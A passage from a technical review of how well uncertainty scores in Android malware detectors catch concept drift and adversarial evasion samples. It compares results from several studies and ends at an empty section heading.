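A fixed rejection threshold shows how the scores changed over time. Herzog and colleagues set one threshold on the first half of 2022, at a level that would have rejected 400 apps a month, and kept it. The number of apps then fell from 5,600 a month to 1,700, which they calculate would alone lower average monthly rejections by about 100. DeepDrebin's average fell to 104, and thirteen of the sixteen scores gave fewer than 300 rejections a month. DeepDrebin thus became more confident while its F1 fell. Retraining may be partly responsible, since it alters the network that produces the scores. Either way, an operator who tracked only the number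 of rejections would have seen it fall as the detector got worse.

Recalculating the threshold every month from the previous six months keeps the queue closer to the target. With this method, DeepDrebin rejected 333 apps a month on average. Some shortfall is unavoidable while the number of incoming apps is falling, because the threshold is based on busier months.

### Why rejection can lower F1

Herzog and colleagues also measured F1 on the accepted apps alone, using the monthly threshold. F1 is

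2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the malware the detector finds, FP its false alarms and FN the malware it misses. Correctly labelled benign apps do not appear in the formula. Rejecting an error therefore raises F1, rejecting a correct malware detection lowers it, and rejecting a correctly labelled benign app leaves it unchanged.

In a hypothetical month, a detector classifies 3,000 apps, 300 of them malicious. It finds 100 of the malicious apps, misses 200 and raises 60 false alarms. Two uncertainty scores each reject 400 apps, including 70 errors. Score A treats apps near the decision boundary as uncertain and rejects 50 correct detections, 30 false alarms, 40 missed malicious apps and 280 correctly labelled benign apps. Score B rejects only apps labelled benign, 70 of which are actually malicious.

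| | Error rate, accepted apps | F1, accepted apps | F1 if analysts label every rejected app correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 8.7% | 43.5% | – |
| Score A | 7.3% | 34.5% | 59.6% |
| Score B | 7.3% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

Both scores remove the same number of errors and lower the error rate equally, yet accepted-set F1 falls by nine points with score A and rises by eight with score B. The fall with score A need not harm users, because the 50 detections it rejects (last column) go to analysts, who can confirm them. Herzog and colleagues also warn that accepted-set F1 does not estimate detection after review. This metric matters most when analysts are slow or the queue overflows.

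In the real test, nine of the sixteen scores lowered F1 on the accepted predictions. HCC gives the clearest comparison because its two scores rank the same predictions from the same trained networks. Its softmax confidence lowered F1 by 13.3 points, while its pseudo-loss raised F1 by 4.1 points despite finding far fewer errors. Part of this difference may come from the pseudo-loss rejecting more apps (16.2% against 10.2%). So a gain in F1 on the accepted predictions is weak evidence that a score ranks errors well.

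DRMD's result, almost no change, is weak evidence about its own design for rejection, because Herzog and colleagues switched off its reject action and ranked its predictions by the gap between its two outputs. McFadden and colleagues had built a version that learns rejection as a third action alongside the two labels. Each rejection carries a fixed penalty. Rejecting an app it would have labelled correctly adds a penalty of ten times the reward it gave up, while rejecting one it would have labelled wrongly adds a reward of a tenth of the penalty it avoided.

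### Plain confidence and conformal credibility

Rejecting uncertain predictions raised accepted-set F1 from 38.4% to 45.4% with the conformal version of DeepDrebin, but lowered it from 38.5% to 31.1% with plain softmax confidence. Yet credibility, the conformal score, ranked errors slightly worse than softmax did. Its E-AURC was higher, its 400 most uncertain apps included fewer errors, and its failure AUROC fell further. It did better only for the most confident predictions. At 10% coverage, 3.4% of the accepted labels were wrong with credibility and 3.8% with softmax, but at 50% coverage the figures were 5.1% and 4.6%. With the linear Drebin detector, too, better F1 did not reflect a clearly better ranking. E-AURC was almost equal for credibility (5.17) and the plain margin (5.18), but rejection raised F1 by 6.1 points with credibility and lowered it by 7.3 with the margin.

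A likely reason is that credibility compares each app only with others of its predicted class. A detector trained mostly on benign apps tends to be less confident when it labels an app malicious, so a single softmax threshold rejects many of its detections. A detection with modest confidence may still be typical of malware, and then its credibility is high.

The comparison does not isolate the score, because the detectors had different training histories. Plain DeepDrebin received labels for the apps with the lowest softmax confidence, and the conformal versions received them for the apps with the lowest credibility. After the first month the detectors had trained on different apps, and these differences could accumulate over three years. The conformal versions also set aside part of their labelled data for calibration. A fair test would apply both scores to the predictions of one trained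 detector, as the HCC comparison does.

Herzog and colleagues also changed how conformal rejection sets its thresholds. Transcendent, the system they adapted, uses labelled files to set a separate threshold for each class. AURORA sets a single threshold for both classes without labels, so these results apply to credibility as a score, not to Transcendent as a whole.

### Older collections give a better picture

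Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older collections. The table follows DeepDrebin's softmax confidence.

| Collection and test period | Labels a month | F1 | Share of errors among the most uncertain apps (chance) | Failure AUROC, first → last six months | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | 400 | 38.5% | 30.3% (11.7%) | 0.72 → 0.65 | −7.4 |
| Transcendent, 2015–2018 | 400 | 89.9% | 60.5% (15.4%) | 0.88 → 0.72 | +4.5 |
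| APIGraph, 2013–2018 | 400 | 92.8% | 70.6% (11.8%) | 0.86 → 0.90 | +3.3 |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | 400 | 69.7% | 64.0% (37.0%) | 0.78 → 0.75 | +11.0 |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | 50 | 54.2% | 14.3% (4.6%) | 0.76 → 0.46 | +1.0 |

DeepDrebin or its cross-conformal version had the best E-AURC on Transcendent and APIGraph, as on Hypercube. On AndroZoo, the conformal version of linear Drebin did best. The collections differ more in how much rejection helps than in which method ranks first. On all three older collections, rejection raised F1 on the accepted set for DeepDrebin and the four conformal versions at every label budget. Monthly F1 was nearly flat on APIGraph and mostly rose on AndroZoo. Someone who tested only on APIGraph would have concluded that plain confidence works well and improves with time.

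APIGraph may be too easy a test. *ALPHA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose apps for labelling, measured how far later apps differ from earlier ones in two of these collections. The average drift in AndroZoo was about 2.4 times that in APIGraph.

The last row of the table is the most troubling for an operator. With 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 on AndroZoo rose by 1.81 points a month, so the detector appeared to be recovering from drift. But its failure AUROC dropped to 0.46, which means its uncertainty scores had become slightly worse than random at finding errors. Retraining on uncertain apps may have corrected the errors near the decision boundary and left the confident ones, but this can't fully explain the drop, because linear Drebin held steady at 0.83 with the same budget and HCC improved from 0.75 to 0.85. Credibility scores also decayed, with the cross-conformal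 version of DeepDrebin falling from 0.77 to 0.49.

### The test has no deep ensemble

AURORA does not test uncertainty scores from deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout or variational Bayesian networks, so its results cannot settle whether these scores still find errors under drift and monthly retraining.

Two of its detectors come close to using an ensemble or Bayesian uncertainty score. The random forest averages 101 decision trees, and its failure AUROC fell about as much as DeepDrebin's. But trees are a different kind of model from neural networks, and the score uses only their average probability, not their disagreement. MalCertain runs dropout, variational and ensemble models, but here it uses their outputs only to change some "benign" labels to "malicious". Its rejection score is the softmax confidence of one base network. When MalCertain changes a label, the score is still the base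 network's confidence in the original label.

A reviewer of an earlier version asked for more general uncertainty methods, and Herzog and colleagues list that request as not addressed. Monte Carlo dropout would be the easiest to add, because their DeepDrebin already trains with a dropout rate of 0.5. Averaging the predictions of the detectors trained with the five seeds would not make a fair ensemble, because labels were chosen separately for each seed and the ensemble could use up to five times as many labels as a single detector.

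Other recent work has not filled this gap. Yumlembam and colleagues tested rejection with an ensemble under dataset shift, but they used Windows programs and chose the thresholds on labelled validation files. *Uncertainty-Driven Hierarchical Sampling for Unbalanced Continual Malware Detection with Time-Series Update-Based Retrieval* (2025) describes the direct use of such methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, on Android malware as underexplored.

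### Which kinds of drift uncertainty misses

An uncertainty score also determines which apps a detector learns from, so errors the score misses can carry over into training. Han and colleagues divide drift in Android malware into three kinds. The first is new families that behave in ways the training data do not cover. The second is variants of known families that move closer to the boundary with benign apps, for example when attackers repackage them inside harmless ones. The third is a change in how common each family is, even if the families themselves stay the same.

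The division follows a bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which concerns the average error of classifiers drawn from a distribution over weights. In simplified notation,

test error ≤ 2η + d + 2β√e + R.

Here η is the share of new apps outside the region covered by the training data, and the factor β grows as the new apps inside that region become distributed differently from the training apps. The rate at which two classifiers are both wrong on a training app is e, and R is a penalty for complexity. Finally, d is how often two randomly drawn classifiers disagree about a new app. If a share q of the classifiers label an app malicious, two drawn at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.18 when q is 0.9.

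Ordinary uncertainty selection selects the apps with probabilities nearest 0.5 for labeling. This addresses the disagreement term, so it finds variants near the boundary. It misses a new family far from the boundary, because the detector classifies those apps confidently. It also misses changes in each family's share of the malware, which are not visible in any single app. In one test set that Han and colleagues constructed, the smsreg family grew from 6% of the training malware to 40% of the malware in 2018.

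ALPHA therefore works in three stages. It first estimates how densely the training apps fill each part of the feature space, groups the new apps that fall in sparse areas, and requests a label for a representative of each group. It then uses the rest of the labelling budget on the apps with the highest disagreement. Finally, it gives more weight to training apps that are close neighbours of many new apps, and retrains.

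Han and colleagues report that ALPHA improves F1 by 15.4–22.8% over uncertainty selection. These are relative gains on AndroZoo with Drebin features, equal to 9 to 13 percentage points. With HCC's learned features, the difference was at most two points, and on APIGraph it was about one point or less in either direction. The uncertainty baseline was a single linear classifier, not an ensemble.

Han and colleagues removed the stages one at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives F1 on AndroZoo. Its last row comes from a separate set of runs, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

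| Selection method | Drebin features, 50 labels | Drebin features, 400 labels | HCC features, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ALPHA | 65.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Without the new-family stage | 54.7% | 65.0% | 69.1% |
| Without the disagreement stage | 64.9% | 69.4% | 68.6% |
| Without reweighting | 49.6% | 58.6% | 70.4% |
| Uncertainty selection alone | 53.6% | 59.9% | 68.4% |

With Drebin features, the disagreement stage contributed less than a point, and the other two stages contributed much more. But labels for new families did not help without reweighting, and ALPHA then did slightly worse than uncertainty selection alone. With HCC features and 50 labels, the disagreement stage mattered most. So how much the uncertainty score misses depends on how the detector represents an app.

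Five apps from a screen-locking family show how a confident error can remain after retraining. The detector initially labelled four of them benign. One of the four had a disagreement of 0.475, close to the maximum, so ALPHA requested its label. A second differed from it only by a call that starts a media player, which occurs almost entirely in benign apps, and had a disagreement of just 0.310. Retraining on the first app corrected both labels. The other two of the four had disagreements below 0.3 and stayed mislabelled.

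Han and colleagues also measured disagreement with actual ensembles, each trained on random resamples of the data. With 200 labels a month on AndroZoo, the ensembles gave the same F1 as their formula on Drebin features (70.6%) and about one point more on HCC features. However, this test shows which labels improve the next detector, and labeling an app can help even if the current detector classifies it correctly.

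The detectors in AURORA also used uncertainty or a similar score to choose which apps to label for training, so they may have kept missing the same kinds of drift. Herzog and colleagues did not include a detector that learns from randomly chosen apps, so their results cannot show how much this selection contributed to the decay.

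## Do evasion samples look uncertain to the detector?

Attackers alter evasion samples to get a benign label. Li and colleagues concluded that uncertainty scores cannot identify these samples, but Doan and colleagues concluded that the scores of Bayesian networks can.

### Near-certain benign labels

The attacker in Li and colleagues' experiment cannot inspect the detector, so the researchers trained a substitute, a DeepDrebin network with 160 units per hidden layer instead of 200. They altered malware from the Drebin test set to evade the substitute, using two attacks, one much stronger than the other. Each attack produced 1,100 altered apps, which the researchers ran through all 24 of their detectors. The table gives the percentage of malware detected, as a range over the six versions of each detector.

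| Detector | Unaltered malware | Milder attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.0–96.6 | 64.6–69.9 | 0 |
| MultimodalNN | 96.8–97.8 | 84.3–89.6 | 0 |
| DeepDroid | 87.3–95.0 | 82.0–92.8 | 84.0–93.6 |
| Droidetec | 98.1–99.2 | 88.8–96.2 | 66.0–80.9 |

DeepDroid lost little because it reads an app's machine instructions, which the substitute did not use. It was still affected because keeping an altered app working also involved changing those instructions. Li and colleagues found no effective way to aim an attack at the other three detectors, so these figures don't show how well DeepDroid would resist an attack on its own features.

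A detection rate of 0% would matter less if the detector were unsure of its labels, because it could then reject the apps. Li and colleagues did not report the entropy of the altered apps, but their other measures largely determine it. Under the stronger attack, five of the six DeepDrebin versions had an average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 33.22, which equals −log₂(10⁻¹⁰). Programs often replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If that minimum was 10⁻¹⁰, then 33.22 is the largest loss a single app can have, and an average of 33.22 means practically all 1,100 apps reached it. The ensemble, the dropout version and the variational version all gave the altered apps essentially zero probability of being malware.

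The sixth version, which used temperature scaling, had an NLL of 7.0 and an expected calibration error of 0.992. When every test app is malicious, this error is one minus the average malware probability, so the average probability was 0.008. The average entropy was therefore at most about 0.07 bits. With a rejection threshold of 0.5 bits, the detector would have accepted at least 85% of the altered apps as benign.

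The versions differ more clearly under the milder attack. The table below shows DeepDrebin's results. Its last column estimates the malware probability of a typical missed app as a geometric mean, assuming the apps still detected added nothing to the NLL.

| DeepDrebin version | Detected, milder attack | NLL | Malware probability of a typical missed app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 66.1% | 4.78 | 0.00006 |
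| Temperature scaling | 66.1% | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.2% | 1.64 | 0.03 |
| Variational | 69.9% | 1.03 | 0.09 |
| Deep ensemble | 64.8% | 3.30 | 0.002 |
| Weighted ensemble | 64.6% | 2.94 | 0.003 |

The estimates in the last column are lower bounds, but the ensemble's would stay below 0.006 even if each detected app had added a full bit, the most a correct label can add. An operator who accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.95 would reject the typical app that the variational version misses but accept the typical app that the ensemble misses. Temperature scaling also brings the probability close to that cut-off, but it doesn't change how a single network ranks the files, so it would bring many other files closer too.

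Li and colleagues suggest that combining several vulnerable networks can lower robustness, since the weighted ensemble did worst for DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN. It did best for DeepDroid, however, and none of the six versions was best for all four detectors.

### Evasion samples with high mutual information

Doan and colleagues expected the opposite result. They assume that an attacker looks for the smallest change that turns the label from malicious to benign, and most changes to a program would break it. The altered file should then end up just past the decision boundary, in a region with few training files, where mutual information should be high.

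They tested this on Android apps, Windows programs and PDF documents. One Android attack produced working apps from more than 4,600 malicious ones. The other Android attacks changed only the feature vectors, which gives the attacker more freedom because an altered vector need not correspond to any working app. For the first two attacks in the table, the budget is the largest number of Drebin features the attack may change.

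The table gives AUROCs, not detection rates. Each AUROC is the probability that an altered malicious file gets a higher uncertainty score than an unaltered benign one. The score is mutual information, except for the single network, for which only predictive entropy can be computed. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) trains ten networks together and pushes their weights apart.

| Attack | Budget | Single network | Dropout | Variational | Deep ensemble | SVGD |
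|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Android apps | 30 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Working Android apps | 90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Android vectors, strong attack | 30 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Android vectors, strong attack | 90 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Android vectors, weaker attack | 5 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Android vectors, weaker attack | 15 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
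| PDF documents | 7 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| PDF documents | 8 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

For Windows, Doan and colleagues used 1,001 working programs that another group had altered and released. They report results consistent with those for Android, but show them only in a plot.

SVGD did best in every row. The other results are less favourable than the paper's title, *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, suggests. Under the strong attack on vectors, the dropout and variational networks scored between 0.15 and 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. They usually gave the altered malware lower uncertainty scores than ordinary benign apps, so rejecting the most uncertain predictions would have sent analysts the benign apps first. Li and colleagues had found the same for these methods under their stronger attack.

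A high AUROC does not guarantee that a small analyst queue would catch the evasion samples. An AUROC of 0.97 could mean that 97% of the altered apps score above every benign app, or that every altered app scores just above 97% of the benign ones. A threshold that rejects the most uncertain 1% of benign apps would catch nearly all the altered apps in the first case and none in the second. The AUROC also covers all the altered apps, including any that the detector still labelled malicious.

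None of these attacks was designed to keep uncertainty low. The attacker in Doan and colleagues' paper knows the detector's weights and training data but uses this knowledge only to change the label. Under the stricter standard in *PAD* (2023), a study of defences for malware detectors, an evasion sample must mislead both the malware detector and, if there is one, a second detector that looks for altered files. Doan and colleagues tested only attacks on the malware detector, and they acknowledge that uncertainty alone may not be a strong defence.

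### What could explain the disagreement

Li and colleagues worked mainly with entropy, while Doan and colleagues emphasise mutual information. This difference cannot explain the conflict, because mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so both scores are practically zero when the averaged malware probability is 10⁻¹⁰.

Doan and colleagues' comparison of entropy and mutual information gave mixed results. For SVGD and the ensemble, the two scores usually gave AUROCs within three points of each other. The variational network gained much more from using mutual information under the weaker attacks, with its AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.86 in one case. With dropout, entropy was the better score for the working Android apps, at 0.76 against 0.68 for a budget of 30.

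The quality of the posterior approximation is a more plausible explanation. Li and colleagues did not test SVGD, and the two studies mostly agree about strong attacks when the SVGD results are excluded. Doan and colleagues credit the diversity of the SVGD networks, which they found to be higher on the altered apps than with any other method. But they measured diversity as an average KL divergence, which is the mutual information itself, so a high value only restates the result.

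The reason SVGD does so much better than random restarts is also unclear, since its repulsion separates the networks' weights but not necessarily their predictions. Under the strong attack, its AUROC stayed near 0.98 while the ensemble's fell from 0.75 to 0.54. One possible reason is that the attack was aimed at different networks. Doan and colleagues chose the malware for the working apps from the files that their "base network" had detected, and they don't make clear whether they recomputed the changes for each Bayesian detector. An attack calculated against the SVGD networks would be a harder test.

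The two studies also differ in how far past the decision boundary the altered files go. Suppose two networks both give a malicious app a logit of 6, and each change to the app lowers the logit by 0.5 in the first network and 0.3 in the second.

| Changes | Malware probability, network 1 | Malware probability, network 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
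| 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.0000008 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

After 16 changes, the label is "benign", but the networks disagree and either score would lead to rejection. After 40 changes, both networks give "benign" a probability close to 1, and the entropy is lower than for the unaltered malware. Averaging more networks would not help if the changes pushed all their predictions toward "benign".

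The results fit this pattern fairly well. In Li and colleagues' stronger attack, malware probabilities reached the numerical minimum. In Doan and colleagues' strong attack on vectors, the ensemble's AUROC fell steadily as the budget rose from 30 to 60 to 90. Under the weaker attacks, with budgets of 5 to 15, more changes made the altered apps look more uncertain, as expected if they were still near the boundary. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

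The weakest part of Doan and colleagues' argument is the assumption that attackers make the smallest possible change. Someone who alters a photograph may want the change to be invisible, which limits its size. A malicious app has to keep working, but it can contain a lot of unused content, so an attacker has little reason to stop at the detector's decision boundary.

At the extreme, the altered malware has exactly the same feature vector as a benign app. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) points out that no learning algorithm can prevent this. It divides the extra error that an attack causes into two parts:

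extra error = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)].

Here f* is the best possible classifier before the attack, f′ is the best possible one under attack, and E and E_a are the error rates without and with the attack. Retraining on evasion samples can remove the second part, because it replaces f* with f′. The first part remains until the detector gets better features. Uncertainty scores have the same limit, because a benign app and an altered malicious one with identical vectors get identical scores. If the training data contain many such benign apps, those scores will be low.

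### When a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

Some researchers have expected more of Bayesian networks for theoretical reasons. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They count an input as adversarial if it lies far from the training data and the network still labels it confidently, or if it is a slightly changed version of a confidently labelled input and the network confidently gives it a different label.

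The proof needs two conditions. The first is that the network's design builds in every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, so that learning one training example also teaches the network all its valid variants. The second is that mutual information rises fast enough outside the neighbourhood of the training data. Gal and Smith also assume that no training input has both labels. With a confidence requirement of 0.9, the argument goes as follows:

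1. The network gives every training example and every valid variant of it a probability of exactly 0 or 1, matching the true label.
2. Its output changes continuously with the input. Each example therefore has a small ball around it in which the label stays the same and the confidence stays above 0.9.
3. Outside all these balls, the second condition puts mutual information above 0.47 bits, the entropy of a prediction of 0.9.
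4. Predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information. The probability outside the balls must therefore lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and a detector that requires a confidence of 0.9 rejects the input.

Every input is thus either close to an example with the same label or rejected. Gal and Smith state explicitly that the theorem does not establish that any real network meets the conditions. In practice, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the labels of real data, and the uncertainty of some Bayesian networks increases too slowly or not at all.

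Malware detection makes both conditions harder to meet. Adding an unused permission to an app does not make it less malicious, so it would not change an ideal detector's output. DeepDrebin's output does change, and evasion attacks exploit this.

The balls are also a problem for Drebin vectors. These contain only zeros and ones, so two different vectors are at least 1 apart, and a ball with a radius below 1 contains only the training vector itself. Unless the built-in transformations cover many more vectors, the network could satisfy the theorem by rejecting every app whose vector was not in its training data, which would be secure but useless. With larger balls, altered malware could fall inside the ball of a benign app. Under the theorem, the "benign" label would be correct there, because the theorem assumes that every input in a ball shares the training example's label. That assumption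 can fail because whether a program is malicious depends on what it does, and two programs with the same vector can do different things.

Gal and Smith also tested real networks on images of handwritten digits. They approximated the ideal with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Many researchers treat this sampling method as the best available approximation to the posterior, but it is too slow for large networks. Under the larger of two limits on how much each image could change, an attack changed the predicted label of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the HMC network. Random noise of the same size changed the label of 23% of images for the HMC network, so the attack did only slightly better than noise.

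Dropout did worse than HMC. Gal and Smith found "holes" far from the training data where dropout's mutual information was close to zero but HMC's was not. In these holes, they found meaningless images that the network labelled with high confidence. An ensemble of separately trained dropout networks removed many of the holes, which is consistent with ensembles doing better in Doan and colleagues' experiments.

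### *Attacking Bayes* re-tests the claims

Claims that Bayesian networks resist attacks are reliable only if the attacks used to test them were strong. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code behind several such claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks. In one common error, the code converted the network's outputs into probabilities twice. Another error let the gradients shrink to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow.

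One earlier study had reported 97.0% accuracy under attack for an HMC network and 93.8% for a variational one. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the accuracies fell to 2.2% and 0.1%. They also corrected and re-ran a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, which had found that the mutual information of a dropout network could help detect altered photographs of cats and dogs. In the corrected run, rejection did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

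Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on images. Their attacker knows the whole network and can draw samples from its posterior. Half of the test images were clean and half were altered, and the network rejected images in order of predictive entropy. For handwritten digits, the table gives the accuracy on the accepted images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network labels all clean images correctly and all altered ones wrongly, this average is 87.5% when it rejects all the altered images first, 50% when it rejects images in random order, and 12.5% when it rejects all the clean images first.

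| Method | One-step attack on the label | Repeated attack on the label | Repeated attack on the label, then on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Variational, over weights | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Variational, over functions | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |

Results from the one-step attack explain some of the earlier optimism. This attack makes a single change in the most promising direction and leaves the network more uncertain about the altered images than the clean ones, so rejection works. The figures can exceed 87.5% because the attack does not fool the network on every image. Attacks that improve the change over many steps made the three methods that need less computation reject clean images before altered ones, even when the attacks did not target the uncertainty score. Doan and colleagues measured the same reversal for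 dropout and variational networks on Android vectors.

HMC held up best on digits and was the only method to stay above 50%. On clothing images it fell to 47.7% under the repeated attack and 41.3% when the attack also targeted uncertainty. A better approximation to the posterior helps, as Doan and colleagues argue, but even with the best one available, uncertainty was not a reliable warning. Feng and colleagues could use HMC only for networks with about 100,000 weights, a twentieth of the size of DeepDrebin with 10,000 features.

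Feng and colleagues got a much worse result for HMC than Gal and Smith did, with accuracy on altered digit images falling to 0.6%. Two differences between the attacks could explain this. Feng and colleagues allowed larger changes, and they averaged the predictions of ten sampled networks at each step, while Gal and Smith drew one new network per step. An attack on the average prediction targets the output that the detector will use.

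These experiments all use images, and their results may not fully carry over to malware. An attacker can adjust every pixel slightly, but changes to a program must leave it working. In Doan and colleagues' results, this restriction made evasion samples easier to detect. With a budget of 30 features, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.94 for working apps and 0.75 for feature vectors alone. The AUROC for working apps still fell to 0.89 when the budget tripled.

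### Attacks that target the uncertainty score

If a detector rejects uncertain files, a capable attacker will try to lower the uncertainty as well as change the label. Early research on Gaussian processes, a Bayesian model without a neural network, found that this was possible. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) first reported in *How Wrong Am I?* that even simple uncertainty thresholds rejected altered inputs in many cases. But the same four researchers then found, in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018), that confidence and uncertainty could both look normal when the output was wrong.

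Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, studied attacks on the uncertainty itself. They trained a small variational network only on handwritten digits, then tested it on images of digits and letters. Without an attack, the letters had higher predictive entropy than the digits. An attacker who knows the network can raise the entropy of the digits or lower that of the letters. Attacks limited to fairly small changes to each image almost eliminated the difference. Keeping only the most certain images then no longer produced high accuracy.

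Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, which is mildly encouraging for malware detection because an attacker who wants a malicious file accepted needs low entropy. But the advantage may be small, because Li and colleagues' stronger attack produced near-zero entropy without targeting it and without access to the detector.

An attacker may also want to raise uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) considers attackers who manipulate the uncertainty score, whether or not the label is right, to disrupt the person or program that relies on it. In malware detection, they could fill the analysts' queue with harmless files that look uncertain. A detector that sets its threshold from the ranking of recent scores, as in Herzog and colleagues' simulation, would then raise the threshold and accept genuinely doubtful files that it used to reject.

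*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) identified only one earlier study that had proposed defences against such attacks. That study suggested two: training on inputs whose confidence an attack had distorted, and adjusting the scores afterwards.

The missing malware experiment would combine working files, SVGD or another strong method, and an attacker who knows the detector and tries to lower both the malware probability and the uncertainty score. In their 2025 study of Windows programs, Yumlembam and colleagues cite both Li and colleagues and Doan and colleagues, but they ask about dataset shift. They also write that Li and colleagues showed that uncertainty can help detect adversarial examples, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues' experiment found.

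### Making the detector harder to evade

Another approach is to make evasion harder, so that less depends on the uncertainty score. Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined it with Bayesian networks in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*. They altered feature vectors instead of programs, which avoids having to build millions of working files. Altered programs can produce only some of the vectors an attacker could write down directly, so a network that resists all allowed changes to the vectors should also resist the corresponding changes to programs.

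Their method was more robust under attacks with larger budgets, by up to 15%, on more than 20 million files. They also proved a bound on the difference between the detector's risk under attack and its ordinary risk. These results concern labels and do not establish that the evasion samples the detector still misses have high uncertainty, which a reject option would need. The later study by Doan and colleagues lists extra computation and lower accuracy on unaltered files as drawbacks of adversarial training, and it presents uncertainty as a way to avoid them.

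The way a system combines its networks may also matter. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware, argues that averaging can be a weakness if the attacker can see the ensemble's confidence, because the attacker can make small changes to an app and keep those that move the average toward "benign". *DeepTrust* instead arranges its detectors in a fixed sequence, where each one either decides the label or passes the app on. It therefore lacks the averaged probability that an ensemble uses to compute predictive entropy and mutual information.

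Li and colleagues' results suggest giving the detectors different features. The apps that evaded every version of DeepDrebin evaded few versions of DeepDroid, even though ten DeepDrebin networks all classified them as benign. Disagreement between a detector that uses Drebin strings and one that uses instructions would have exposed many of these apps. An attacker who knew about both detectors could try to evade both, but would have to find changes that work against both sets of features.

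## Can the score tell a drifted file from an evasion sample?

A detector can reject a doubtful file without knowing why it is doubtful. Karbab, for example, groups evasion samples with other files unlike the training data, and describes epistemic uncertainty as the way to reject both. An operator may still want to know the cause, because the remedies differ. If files have drifted, the operator needs to label them and retrain the detector. An evasion sample means someone is trying to get past the detector, so the operator may want to block the source and choose features that are harder to manipulate.

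### A test with three groups

Experiments on drift and evasion usually compare unusual files with ordinary ones, which does not test whether the score can separate drifted files from evasion samples. To test this, one trained detector scores ordinary files from the training period, drifted files from later, and evasion samples. The result is the AUROC between the last two groups, the probability that a random evasion sample scores higher than a random drifted file. At 0.5, the score does not separate them. Values near 0 and near 1 both mean good separation, with drifted files scoring higher near 0 and evasion samples scoring higher near 1.

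A score can have high AUROCs for both drifted files and evasion samples against ordinary files and still fail to tell the two groups apart. Suppose every drifted file and every evasion sample scores above 95% of the ordinary files and below the other 5%. Each group then has an AUROC of 0.95 against ordinary files. The AUROC between the two groups could still be 1 if the evasion samples all score above the drifted files, 0 if they all score below them, or 0.5 if the two are evenly mixed.

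The drifted files and evasion samples also have to be comparable. Evasion samples are all malicious, while most new apps are benign, so a score that differs between malicious and benign files could appear to separate evasion from drift. A fair test would compare drifted malware with evasion samples, both labelled benign by the detector. The evasion samples would be made from malware of the training period, so that they are not drifted as well.

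No malware study appears to have published an AUROC for telling drifted files from evasion samples. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) came closest in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They found that a drift detector can flag heavily altered malware as drifted, but that carefully chosen changes can evade it.

Chiang and Lee (2022) compared all three groups for text in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, using language models trained to classify film reviews or news articles. For most comparisons, they used 500 ordinary texts, 500 from a different collection, and 500 in which an attack had replaced words with synonyms until the predicted label changed. They measured how unusual each text looked in each of the model's 12 layers.

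Texts from other collections already looked unusual in the first layer. The altered texts looked ordinary there and stood out clearly only in the last two layers, but the models tended to be less confident about them. Chiang and Lee therefore first use the model's internal features to pick out the texts from other collections, then use its confidence to pick out the altered ones. They report excellent results across many combinations of texts and attacks.

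Drifted files and evasion samples are probably harder to tell apart in malware. The synonym attacks stop once the label changes, which leaves the text near the decision boundary, but a malware author can keep modifying a file well past that point. The foreign texts also differ more sharply from the training data than most drifted files do. A news article is very different from a film review, while next year's banking malware may closely resemble this year's.

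### Doan and colleagues' drift experiment

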